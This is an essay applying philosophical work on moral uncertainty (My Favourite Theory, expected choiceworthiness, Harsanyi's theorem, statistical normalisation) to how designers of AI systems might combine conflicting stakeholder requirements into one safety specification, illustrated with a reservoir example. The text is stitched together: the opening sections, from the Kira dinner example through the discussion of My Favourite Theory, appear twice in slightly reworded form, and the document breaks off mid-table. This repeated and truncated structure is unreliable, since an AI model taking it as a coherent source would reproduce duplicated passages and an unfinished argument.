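# Bargaining among moral theories and bargaining among stakeholders: what work on moral uncertainty implies for AI systems that serve many people

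## Choosing for an undecided person and choosing for a divided group

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. A person can know everything about how a pig lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Philosophers who study the subject mostly set aside which theory is true and ask what an uncertain person should do in the meantime, since people still have to make decisions while the debate continues. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe *Moral Uncertainty* as only the second modern book on the topic, though Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem centuries ago.

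In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, which favours the linguine, and 10% in a view that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% goes to an absolute prohibition on pork, which permits either of the other dishes. If Kira follows her most credible view, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also considers how much is at stake under each view, she probably eats the curry, because the human-centred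 view favours the pie only for a little extra enjoyment, while the other views' objections concern the slaughter of animals or the breach of an absolute rule.

Kira's problem becomes a group's problem if each view is held by a different guest and the kitchen can cook only one dish. The numbers can stay the same.

### One specification for people who disagree

Designers of an AI system that serves many people face the problem of choosing for a divided group. They have to write a safety specification, a formal statement of what the system must achieve or avoid, so that someone can check its behaviour. The stakeholders (the affected people or groups whose requirements are meant to count) may each want a different specification, but the system uses only one.

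The wording of that specification matters a great deal in one family of designs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings, and the specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not. An output has to pass the verifier before it reaches the world, so the specification is enforced as written.

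A proof of this kind covers only the specification as written. If the specification allows a thin flood margin, the proof can be sound and still guarantee only a thin margin. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the risk criteria in the specification "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, since outsiders can audit them, and that parties who barely trust one another can all check the same certificate, much as states check one another's compliance with nuclear treaties. These are real advantages, but they require a specification to exist already, and the definition leaves open how deliberation should turn conflicting requirements into a single text.

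In one example, they propose giving a self-driving car a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. When two rules conflict, the car follows the higher-ranked one. Whoever ranks the rules therefore settles a dispute between passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, possibly without noticing it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research directions. The British research agency ARIA also funds such work. According to its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, however, timely international consensus on a "gatekeeper" workflow has become less likely, and the agency has moved money towards tools.

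### A reservoir with two stakeholders

Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir. This is plausible, since Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply and dams among the infrastructure their approach might secure, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* includes energy grid balancing among its possible demonstrations. The operators want to sell as much power as they can, while the residents downstream want a large safety margin against floods. Both groups have equal weight, and the designers have three candidate specifications.

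| Specification | Operators' utility | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, high output | 1 | 0 |
| B, balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C, cautious | 0 | 1 |

The numbers come from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), which assigns them to two moral theories. The reservoir setting is invented.

The designers may also use a lottery, which selects each option with a fixed probability. For instance, they could draw lots at the start of each year to decide which specification applies. A party's utility for a lottery is the average of its utilities for the options, weighted by their probabilities. So B's utility of 0.7 for the operators means that they would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The residents would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of C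 and a 30% chance of A.

The 0 and the 1 only label each party's worst and best option. Utilities like these lie on an interval scale, which fixes the ratios between differences but not the zero point or the unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, give different figures for the same temperature, but if Tuesday's rise was twice Monday's on one scale, it was also twice Monday's on the other. If a function u represents what a party wants, then so does k·u + c, for any positive number k and any number c. Multiplying every figure in the operators' column by 100 therefore doesn't change what the operators want, but it puts A far ahead of B when the two columns are added. Adding the columns requires normalisation, a rescaling that makes the parties' numbers comparable, and there is more than one way to do it.

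Some comparisons need no common scale. An option is Pareto-dominated when another is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each side 0.5, and B gives each side 0.7, so B dominates the coin toss. Any other lottery with some chance of both A and C is also dominated, by a lottery that shifts some of that probability to B. If one percentage point moves from A to B and another from C to B, each party loses 0.01 and gains 0.014.

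The options that pass this test make up the Pareto frontier. Here it consists of A, B, C, every lottery between A and B, and every lottery between B and C. An even lottery between A and B, for example, gives the operators 0.85 and the residents 0.35. Pareto reasoning rules out wasteful options, but choosing between B and that lottery, or even between B and A, requires another criterion.

### How the two problems line up

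In work on moral uncertainty, theories take the place of the stakeholders in the reservoir case. A theory's weight is the person's credence in it, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the person assigns to its being true. Choiceworthiness takes the place of utility, and is a number representing how strong the reasons for an option are according to the theory.

| Undecided person | Divided group | At the reservoir |
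|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | Stakeholder | Operators, residents |
| Credence | Voting weight | 0.5 each |
| Choiceworthiness | Utility | The figures for A, B and C |
| Rule for acting under moral uncertainty | Rule for group choice | Still to choose |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) | Maximising the weighted sum of utilities | B with 0.7, against 0.5 for A and for C, if the two scales are comparable |

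MacAskill and colleagues set out most of this correspondence in a chapter based on William MacAskill's 2016 article "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem". They describe both problems as finding "the best compromise", either between people with competing preferences or between theories with competing recommendations. They drew the comparison because economists had spent decades working out which rules for combining preferences are possible when people supply only rankings, or when nobody can compare one person's gains with another's. Moral theories raise both difficulties, so results about voters might transfer to theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly borrow from bargaining theory, observing that parts of the agent are in conflict but only the agent as a whole can act.

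*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a flooding quarry with 10 giraffes trapped in one shaft, 20 canaries in another, and one pile of bricks. The decision-maker is split evenly between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for a quarter as much. Blocking the canaries' shaft saves 20 units of value on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. Blocking the giraffes' shaft saves 10 on both. Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence blocks neither shaft properly, and every animal dies. Kaczmarek and colleagues then ask what the two philosophers would do if they stood at the quarry in person. Neither would insist on half the bricks, knowing that the other would use the rest on the other shaft. Kaczmarek and colleagues take this as a reason to treat moral uncertainty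 as a problem of cooperation.

Some rows of the table fit better than others. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories, unlike voters in an ordinary election, do not count equally. They therefore compare credences with weighted votes, such as those of the European Council, where a state's votes depend on its population. This accounts for the unequal weights, but a credence is supposed to follow the evidence, whereas people decide voting weights, so giving the residents a weight of 0.5 does not mean they have a 50% chance of being right.

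The disanalogy that MacAskill and colleagues take more seriously concerns the information each party supplies. Some theories provide an interval scale, on which the gaps between options can be compared. Utilitarianism does this because it ranks gambles. If saving one person for certain is as good as an even chance of saving two others or nobody, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from one to two. Kant's ethics, on their reading, gives only an order. Murder is worse than lying, which is worse than failing to help, but the gaps between them cannot be compared. An undecided person may have to combine both sorts of theory, while economists generally assume that everyone in a group supplies the same sort of information. The designer of an AI system may face the same mixture as the undecided person, since a power company can put a price on every lost megawatt-hour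 while a household may only be able to rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues do not draw this inference about stakeholders.

### The simplest answer: My Favourite Theory

The simplest rule for an undecided person, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. This rule doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's. The philosopher Edward Gracely, an early defender, saw that as its main attraction, because he thought that if such comparisons are meaningless, the only remaining option is to follow the likeliest theory.

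The best-known fault of My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 51% credence in a theory that permits option A and calls option B slightly wrong, and 49% in a theory that permits B and calls A gravely wrong. My Favourite Theory selects A. Most people would choose B, accepting a 51% chance of a minor wrong to avoid a 49% chance of a grave one.

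A defender can reply that "slightly" and "gravely" depend on the comparison between theories that the rule was meant to avoid. MacAskill and colleagues give a case that avoids this objection because it uses only rankings of the options. A judge can convict a man she believes innocent, which will appease a mob, or she can call a retrial or acquit him. A theory with 35% of her credence ranks these convict, retrial, acquit. One with 34% ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and one with 31% ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. My Favourite Theory tells her to convict, which is the worst option according to 65% of her credence, although every theory ranks a retrial first or second. I see no way to defend the rule against this case, because it uses only the top option in a single theory's ranking.

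## Choosing for an undecided person and choosing for a divided group

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. A person can know everything about how a pig lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Philosophers who study the subject mostly ask what someone in this position should do, rather than which theory is true, since people have to make decisions before that question is settled. The field is young. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe *Moral Uncertainty* as only the second modern book on the topic, though Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem centuries ago.

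*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, which favours the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a flat prohibition on pork, which permits either of the other dishes. If Kira follows her most credible view, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being so. If she also considers how much is at stake on each view, she probably eats the curry, because the extra enjoyment at stake on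 the human-centred view is small compared with the slaughter of animals or the breach of an absolute rule at stake on the others.

Kira's problem becomes a group's problem if a different guest holds each view and the kitchen can cook only one dish. The numbers can stay the same.

### One specification for people who disagree

Designers of an AI system that serves many people face the problem of choosing for a divided group. They have to write a safety specification, a formal statement of what the system must achieve or avoid, which is used to check the system's behaviour. The stakeholders (the people or groups whom the system affects and whose requirements should count) may each want a different specification, but the system runs on only one.

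The wording of that specification matters a great deal in the family of designs described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). These designs combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings, and the specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not. An output has to pass the verifier before it reaches the world, so the design enforces the specification as written.

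A proof of this kind covers only the specification as written. If the specification allows a thin flood margin, the certificate guarantees only a thin flood margin. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the risk criteria in the specification "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, since outsiders can audit them, and that parties who barely trust one another can all check the same certificate, much as states check one another's compliance with nuclear treaties. These advantages are real, but they depend on already having a specification, and the definition leaves open how deliberation should turn conflicting requirements into a single text.

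One of their own examples, a self-driving car, already raises the question. They propose giving the car a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. When two rules conflict, the car follows the higher-ranked one. Whoever ranks the rules therefore settles a dispute between passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, possibly without noticing that there was one.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction. The British research agency ARIA also funds such work. But according to its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, timely international consensus on a "gatekeeper" workflow has become less likely, and the agency has moved money towards tools.

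### A reservoir with two stakeholders

Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir. The setting is plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply and dams among the infrastructure their approach might secure, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists energy grid balancing as a possible demonstration. The operators want to sell as much power as they can, and the residents downstream want a large safety margin against floods. Both groups have equal weight, and the designers have three candidate specifications.

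| Specification | Operators' utility | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, high output | 1 | 0 |
| B, balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C, cautious | 0 | 1 |

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses these numbers for two moral theories. The reservoir setting is invented.

The designers may also use a lottery, which selects each option with a fixed probability. For instance, they could draw lots at the start of each year to decide which specification applies. A party's utility for a lottery is the average of its utilities for the options, weighted by their probabilities. The operators' utility of 0.7 for B therefore means that they would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The residents would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance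 of A.

The 0 and the 1 only label each party's worst and best option. Utilities like these lie on an interval scale, which fixes the ratios between differences but not the zero point or the unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, give different figures for the same temperature, but if Tuesday's rise was twice Monday's on one scale, it was twice Monday's on the other. Likewise, if a function u represents what a party wants, so does k·u + c, for any positive k and any c. Multiplying every figure in the operators' column by 100 therefore doesn't change what the operators want, but when the two columns are added, A now comes out far ahead of B. A sum therefore requires normalisation first, which means rescaling the parties' numbers to make them comparable, and there is more than one way to do it.

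Some options can be compared without a common scale. An option is Pareto-dominated when another is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each party 0.5, and B gives each party 0.7, so B dominates the coin toss. Any lottery with some chance of both A and C is also dominated, by a lottery that gives B more probability. If one percentage point of probability moves from A to B and another from C to B, each party loses 0.01 and gains 0.014.

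The options that survive this test make up the Pareto frontier. Here it consists of A, B, C, every lottery between A and B, and every lottery between B and C. For example, an even lottery between A and B gives the operators 0.85 and the residents 0.35. Pareto reasoning eliminates wasteful options but does not rank those that remain, such as A, B and the even lottery between them.

### How the two problems line up

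In the literature on moral uncertainty, moral theories take the place of the stakeholders in the reservoir example. Each theory is weighted by the person's credence in it, which is the probability the person assigns to its being true. Utilities are replaced by choiceworthiness, a number that represents how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given theory.

| Undecided person | Divided group | At the reservoir |
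|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | Stakeholder | Operators, residents |
| Credence | Voting weight | 0.5 each |
| Choiceworthiness | Utility | The figures for A, B and C |
| Rule for acting under moral uncertainty | Rule for group choice | Still to choose |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC): pick the highest credence-weighted sum | Pick the highest weighted sum of utilities | B with 0.7, against 0.5 for A and for C, if the two scales are comparable |

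MacAskill and colleagues set out most of this correspondence in a chapter based on William MacAskill's 2016 article "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem". They describe each problem as finding "the best compromise", either between people with competing preferences or between theories with competing recommendations. They drew on social choice theory because its researchers had spent decades working out which rules for combining preferences are available when people supply only rankings, or when nobody can compare one person's gains with another's. Moral theories raise both difficulties, so results about voters might also apply to theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly borrow from bargaining theory, observing that parts of the agent are in conflict but only the agent as a whole can act.

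Sometimes the borrowing is literal. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine a flooding quarry with 10 giraffes in one shaft, 20 canaries in another, and one pile of bricks. The decision-maker is split evenly between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for less (a quarter as much, in their example). Blocking the canaries' shaft saves 20 units of value on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. Blocking the giraffes' shaft saves 10 on both. Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence blocks neither shaft properly, and every animal dies. Kaczmarek and colleagues then ask what the two philosophers would do if they came upon the quarry in person. Neither would insist on using half the bricks, knowing what the other meant to do with the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues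 take this as a reason to treat moral uncertainty as a problem of cooperation.

Some rows of the table fit better than others. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories, unlike voters in an ordinary election, do not count equally, so they compare credences with weighted votes, such as those of the European Council, where a state's votes depend on its population. Weighted votes allow for this inequality, but a credence should follow the evidence, whereas people choose voting weights. Giving the residents a weight of 0.5 therefore does not mean that they have an even chance of being right.

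The difference that MacAskill and colleagues take more seriously is in the information each party supplies. Some theories provide an interval scale. Utilitarianism does, because it ranks gambles. If saving one person for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving two others or nobody, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. Kant's ethics, on their reading, provides only an order, in which murder is worse than lying, lying is worse than failing to help, and it makes no sense to ask which gap is wider. An undecided person may have to combine both sorts of theory, while social choice theorists generally assume that everyone in the group supplies the same sort of information.

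For AI systems, the gap between the two problems may be smaller, because some stakeholders can give quantities and others only rankings. A power company can put a price on every lost megawatt-hour, while a household may be able to say only that it prefers C to B and B to A. MacAskill and colleagues do not draw this inference about stakeholders, but if it is right, a designer faces much the same mixture of rankings and quantities as the undecided person.

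### The simplest answer: My Favourite Theory

The simplest rule for an undecided person is to act on the moral theory they consider most likely to be true. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. It never requires anyone to compare one theory's units of value with another's. The philosopher Edward Gracely, an early defender, found this decisive because he thought that if such comparisons are meaningless, the only remaining option is to follow the most likely theory.

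The best-known fault of My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 51% credence in a theory on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which B is permissible and A is gravely wrong. My Favourite Theory selects A. B looks like the better bet, since it carries a 51% chance of a minor wrong instead of a 49% chance of a grave one.

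A defender can reply that "slightly" and "gravely" presuppose the comparison between theories that the rule exists to avoid. MacAskill and colleagues give a case that involves no such quantities. A judge can convict a man she believes innocent, which will appease a mob, or call a retrial, or acquit him. A theory with 35% of her credence ranks these options convict, retrial, acquit. One with 34% ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and one with 31% ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. My Favourite Theory implies that she should convict, even though theories with a combined 65% of her credence rank convicting last and every theory ranks a retrial first or second. The defender's reply doesn't apply here, because the rule goes wrong by using only the top option in one theory's ranking.

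Which theory is the favourite also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If she divides utilitarianism into ten equally plausible versions, each gets 9% and egoism becomes the favourite, so she must do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

None of these works applies the rule to stakeholders, so what follows is inference. In the reservoir case, the rule would select whatever the stakeholder with the most weight prefers. If the operators have 51% of the weight, it selects A, the residents' worst option, and it would still select A if B were worth 0.99 to both sides. If the residents have 51%, it selects C. But if the residents are registered as two groups, one for each bank of the river, with 25.5% each, the operators' 49% becomes the largest share and the rule selects A, even though nobody's preferences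 have changed.

When the weights are equal, the rule gives no answer. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a refined version, break ties by barring a person from acting on a theory that she has violated more recently than its rivals. This stops her from following one theory on Wednesday and punishing herself for it under the other on Thursday. In an individual, that looks like ordinary consistency. At the reservoir, if the operators won the first year, they would win every later year too, because the residents' view would always be the one most recently violated.

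A result about moral theories can therefore also apply to people but mean something different. The model that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use takes utility functions, weights, a set of options and a fallback, and what they prove about the Nash bargaining rule (which multiplies the parties' gains) holds whoever the utilities belong to. Verdicts about particular cases carry over less reliably. If splitting utilitarianism into versions changes the answer, that is a defect in the method, because only the way the theories are counted has changed. But when tenants break away from a landowners' association, there may really be a new party with a claim of its own. Unlike theories, people can also misstate what they want. The correspondence between theories and people is thus a hypothesis that needs a separate test for each part of a method: the common scale, the combining rule, the negotiation, the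 fallback, the scope of the decision and the weights.

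## Putting theories or people on a common scale

The most popular rival to My Favourite Theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), takes the stakes into account by picking the option with the highest credence-weighted sum:

EC(X) = p₁·CW₁(X) + p₂·CW₂(X) + … + pₙ·CWₙ(X)

Here pᵢ is the person's credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(X) is the choiceworthiness of option X on that theory.

MEC can select an option that no theory ranks first, which My Favourite Theory cannot do. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. The reverse is true of another, and a third is a compromise that is slightly wrong either way. Susan can be certain that the compromise is wrong and still have good reason to choose it, because each alternative has an even chance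 of being extremely wrong.

The main argument for MEC is an analogy. Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty about the facts, so moral uncertainty should get the same treatment unless something about it is special. One possible difference is that moral truths hold necessarily, which makes it odd to speak of a 30% chance that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues reply that whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

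They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have reason to spend a lot of money finding out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre.

The analogy doesn't quite justify using a plain weighted average. Some decision theorists think it is permissible to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that if this is right about factual risk, it is right about moral risk too.

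### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this helps a designer who is adding up people. Voting weights are not probabilities, so there is no expectation to take. The best argument for a weighted sum of people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it in 1955 from three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function can represent them as it does in the reservoir table.
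- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, give or take a constant, with no negative weights.

The theorem also has versions for people who are undecided between some options. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, let each person have several utility functions and prefer one lottery to another only when it ranks higher under all of those functions. They also require that if no individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not either. Then, for every combination of the individuals' utility functions, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the functions in that combination. This matters for stakeholders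 such as households, which may have no settled view about flood margins.

The premise about the group's own ranking is the easiest to dispute. If B is unavailable and the choice is between A and C, a group might prefer tossing a coin to picking either outright, because the coin gives each side a chance. The axioms rule out this preference, because under them a lottery can never rank above the better of its two outcomes.

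The three premises don't determine the size of the weights, and as stated they even permit a weight of zero for the residents. The theorem also can't separate a person's weight from the unit of her utilities, since doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling every figure in her column. The same problem would arise for moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues cite Stefan Riedener for an axiomatic defence of maximising expected value under uncertainty about value. If such an argument yields a weighted sum, a weight of 5 might represent a credence of 0.5 in one theory or a credence of 0.05 in another with units ten times larger.

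### The missing exchange rate

Just as multiplying the operators' figures by 100 makes the weighted sum pick A, multiplying the residents' figures by 100 makes it pick C, with 50 against 35.35 for B. More generally, let one unit of the residents' utility count for k units of the operators'. With equal weights, B wins as long as k lies between 3/7 and 7/3. Below that range A wins, and above it C wins. The exchange rate can therefore be quite rough, but somebody has to supply it, because neither column contains it. (The Nash bargaining rule does without one, since it multiplies gains instead of adding them.)

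Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, and philosophers who work on moral uncertainty face a similar problem of intertheoretic comparisons. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) treats the two as formally analogous. Its example involves total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. Halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population doubles the total, so it is wrong on the average view but required on the total view. It is hard to see how to determine whether doing it is more wrong on the average view than refusing is on the total view, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are rarely or never possible.

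If we put total and average utilitarianism on a common scale by matching their units in a case where they agree, the result depends on the case we choose. In a world with one inhabitant, the total and the average are the same number. If the units match there, then in a world of 8 billion people an extra unit of wellbeing for everyone counts for 8 billion on the total view and 1 on the average view. MEC then follows total utilitarianism for almost any credences the person has. If the units match in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, MEC follows average utilitarianism in nearly every real decision.

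### Six ways to normalise

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord try to derive an exchange rate from the statistics of each party's own numbers. Statistical normalisation involves choosing a measure of how spread out the numbers are, then rescaling each party's numbers so that this measure is the same for all parties.

| Method | What it makes equal for every party |
|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst option |
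| Max-mean | Best option minus the average |
| Mean-min | Average minus the worst option |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Average distance from the median option |
| Mean absolute difference | Average distance between two options |

Ted Lockhart proposed the range method for moral theories, which economists already knew as the zero-one rule. Two of its critics, Andrew Sepielli and Amartya Sen, mentioned max-mean and mean-min to show that equalising the range is arbitrary, since other rules look just as even-handed. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord added the remaining three methods. In the reservoir case, all six methods lead to choosing B, because the two columns contain the same three numbers in a different order.

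MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord choose between the methods by appealing to a principle of "equal say", which holds that two theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over what the person does.

The principle counts against max-mean and mean-min. One theory might give nine options a score of 10 and one disastrous option a score of 0, while its mirror image gives nine options 0 and one wonderful option 10. The theories are the same except for direction, so they should have the same influence. But the distance from the average to the best option is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so max-mean gives the first nine times as much influence per unit. Mean-min has the opposite bias.

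Range normalisation treats these two theories alike but fails elsewhere. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist view that sorts acts into forbidden and permitted and makes few distinctions within either group. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. A lie spans the whole absolutist scale, while a few lives span only a few ten-billionths of the utilitarian one. Under range normalisation she must therefore tell the truth, which hardly gives the two theories equal say. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that she would have to do so even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Variance normalisation and the two other new methods do better because they shrink a theory whose options are widely spread for its range, as they are when nearly all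 of them sit at one extreme or the other.

### Two arguments for variance

In addition to examples, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two more formal interpretations of "equal say", and they prefer variance normalisation under both.

One reading of equal say is geometrical. A theory that gives every option the same score can never affect a decision, so it has no say. Perhaps a theory has more say the further it lies from the nearest such flat theory. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph whose axes are the scores of the two options, and the flat theories form the diagonal. Theories with scores of (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) lie about 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1 away from it. Giving them equal say means stretching or shrinking each theory's scores until the distances match. For any number of options, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's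 scores, so matching the distances equalises the variance.

Other measures of distance lead to other methods. Summing the differences on each option leads to the mean absolute deviation from the median, while taking the largest single difference leads to the range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that straight-line distance is not obviously right. Its main attraction is that it treats all directions in the space alike, and preferring that may be a matter of mathematical taste.

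The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. If a person's credence in a theory rises very slightly, the chance that this tips her decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between those options on that theory. Equalising this chance across theories leads to the mean absolute difference. But some decisions matter more than others, as a utilitarian would rather win on a million deaths than on a pinprick. The expected benefit of the extra credence is the chance of tipping the decision times the size of the gap. Since that chance is itself proportional to the gap, the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. Equalising it across theories therefore means equalising the average squared gap between options, which is twice the variance.

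I find the voting argument more persuasive than the geometry, but it assumes ignorance. Before anyone looks at the theories, every option must have the same chance of ranking first, and whether one option is available must be independent of which others are. This is a fair starting point for someone thinking about every decision she might ever face. It fits the reservoir case badly, because everyone there knows who the other side is and roughly what it wants. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not discuss such cases, so this limit on applying the argument to stakeholders is my inference.

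The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents joint work with the same three philosophers, is more favourable to range normalisation. Listing an option twice changes the result of variance normalisation but not of range normalisation. If the reservoir's designers listed A under two names, variance normalisation would make each unit of the operators' utility count for about 7% more relative to the residents'. Variance can also change when two possible worlds differ only in something that no party cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. However, range normalisation lets the worst possible outcome set the scale, and the essay raises the worry that this invites extortion.

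Leicht (2023) proposes giving every theory the same total choiceworthiness to spread across the options, as in cumulative voting. If each theory's worst option counts as zero, this is Sen's mean-min rule, with the bias described above.

### One decision or all of them

All these methods need a list of options. Narrow methods use only the options in the decision at hand, as Lockhart's proposal does. Broad methods set a single exchange rate for all the decisions the person might face, weighting each possible set of options by how probable it was before she had any evidence.

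Narrow methods are much easier to use, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that they can all lead a person to choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Their proof uses three theories and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
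| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method rescales every theory's gap between them to the same size, so it can use only which option each theory favours. Theories R and T, with a combined credence of 0.7, favour Y over X. R and S, also with 0.7, favour Z over Y. S and T, with 0.6, favour X over Z. The person therefore trades X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X. If all three options are available at once, Z wins with a score of 1.1, although X would have beaten it if Y had been unavailable. A committee that revised a safety specification one amendment at a time could cycle in the same way if three groups of stakeholders had these utilities.

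The cycles are part of a wider objection. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that methods which avoid real comparisons between theories, including variance normalisation, sometimes prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory the person believes possible. He makes the same objection to My Favourite Theory, which he once defended. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own account can produce intransitive choices across different situations. They think whether a person ends up with a dominated sequence depends on whether she should plan for later choices, which they treat as a separate question.

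Broad methods avoid these cycles, and they also let each theory count for more in the decisions that matter most to it. A narrow method has to treat the stakes as equal for all theories in every decision, even though whether to tell a lie, for example, may be a minor question on a utilitarian view and a grave one on a Kantian view.

The drawback is that hardly anyone could work out where an option falls in the distribution of everything she might ever choose. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving people a procedure to follow. The designer of an AI system cannot easily give the same reply, because a specification needs an exchange rate that someone can compute. In practice, this pushes designers towards narrow methods.

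### An option nobody wants

The quality of a narrow method's results depends on its list of options. Suppose a consultant adds a specification D to the reservoir's list. D brings the operators heavy penalties and leaves the residents no safer than A does, so its utilities are −9 for the operators and 0 for the residents. B is better than D for both sides, so nobody would choose D.

The operators' figures now run from −9 to 1. Range normalisation rescales them to 1 for A, 0.97 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for D. The residents' figures for A, B and C stay at 0, 0.7 and 1. With equal weights, the sums are 0.5 for A, 0.835 for B and 0.95 for C. Option D, which was never in contention, has moved the choice from B to C and lowered the operators' outcome from 0.7 to 0 on their original scale.

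Variance normalisation does the same, and so do the other four methods. The table gives each side's spread once D is on the list.

| Method | Operators' spread | Residents' spread | Operators' spread ÷ residents' spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Max-mean | 2.83 | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| Mean-min | 7.18 | 0.43 | 16.9 |
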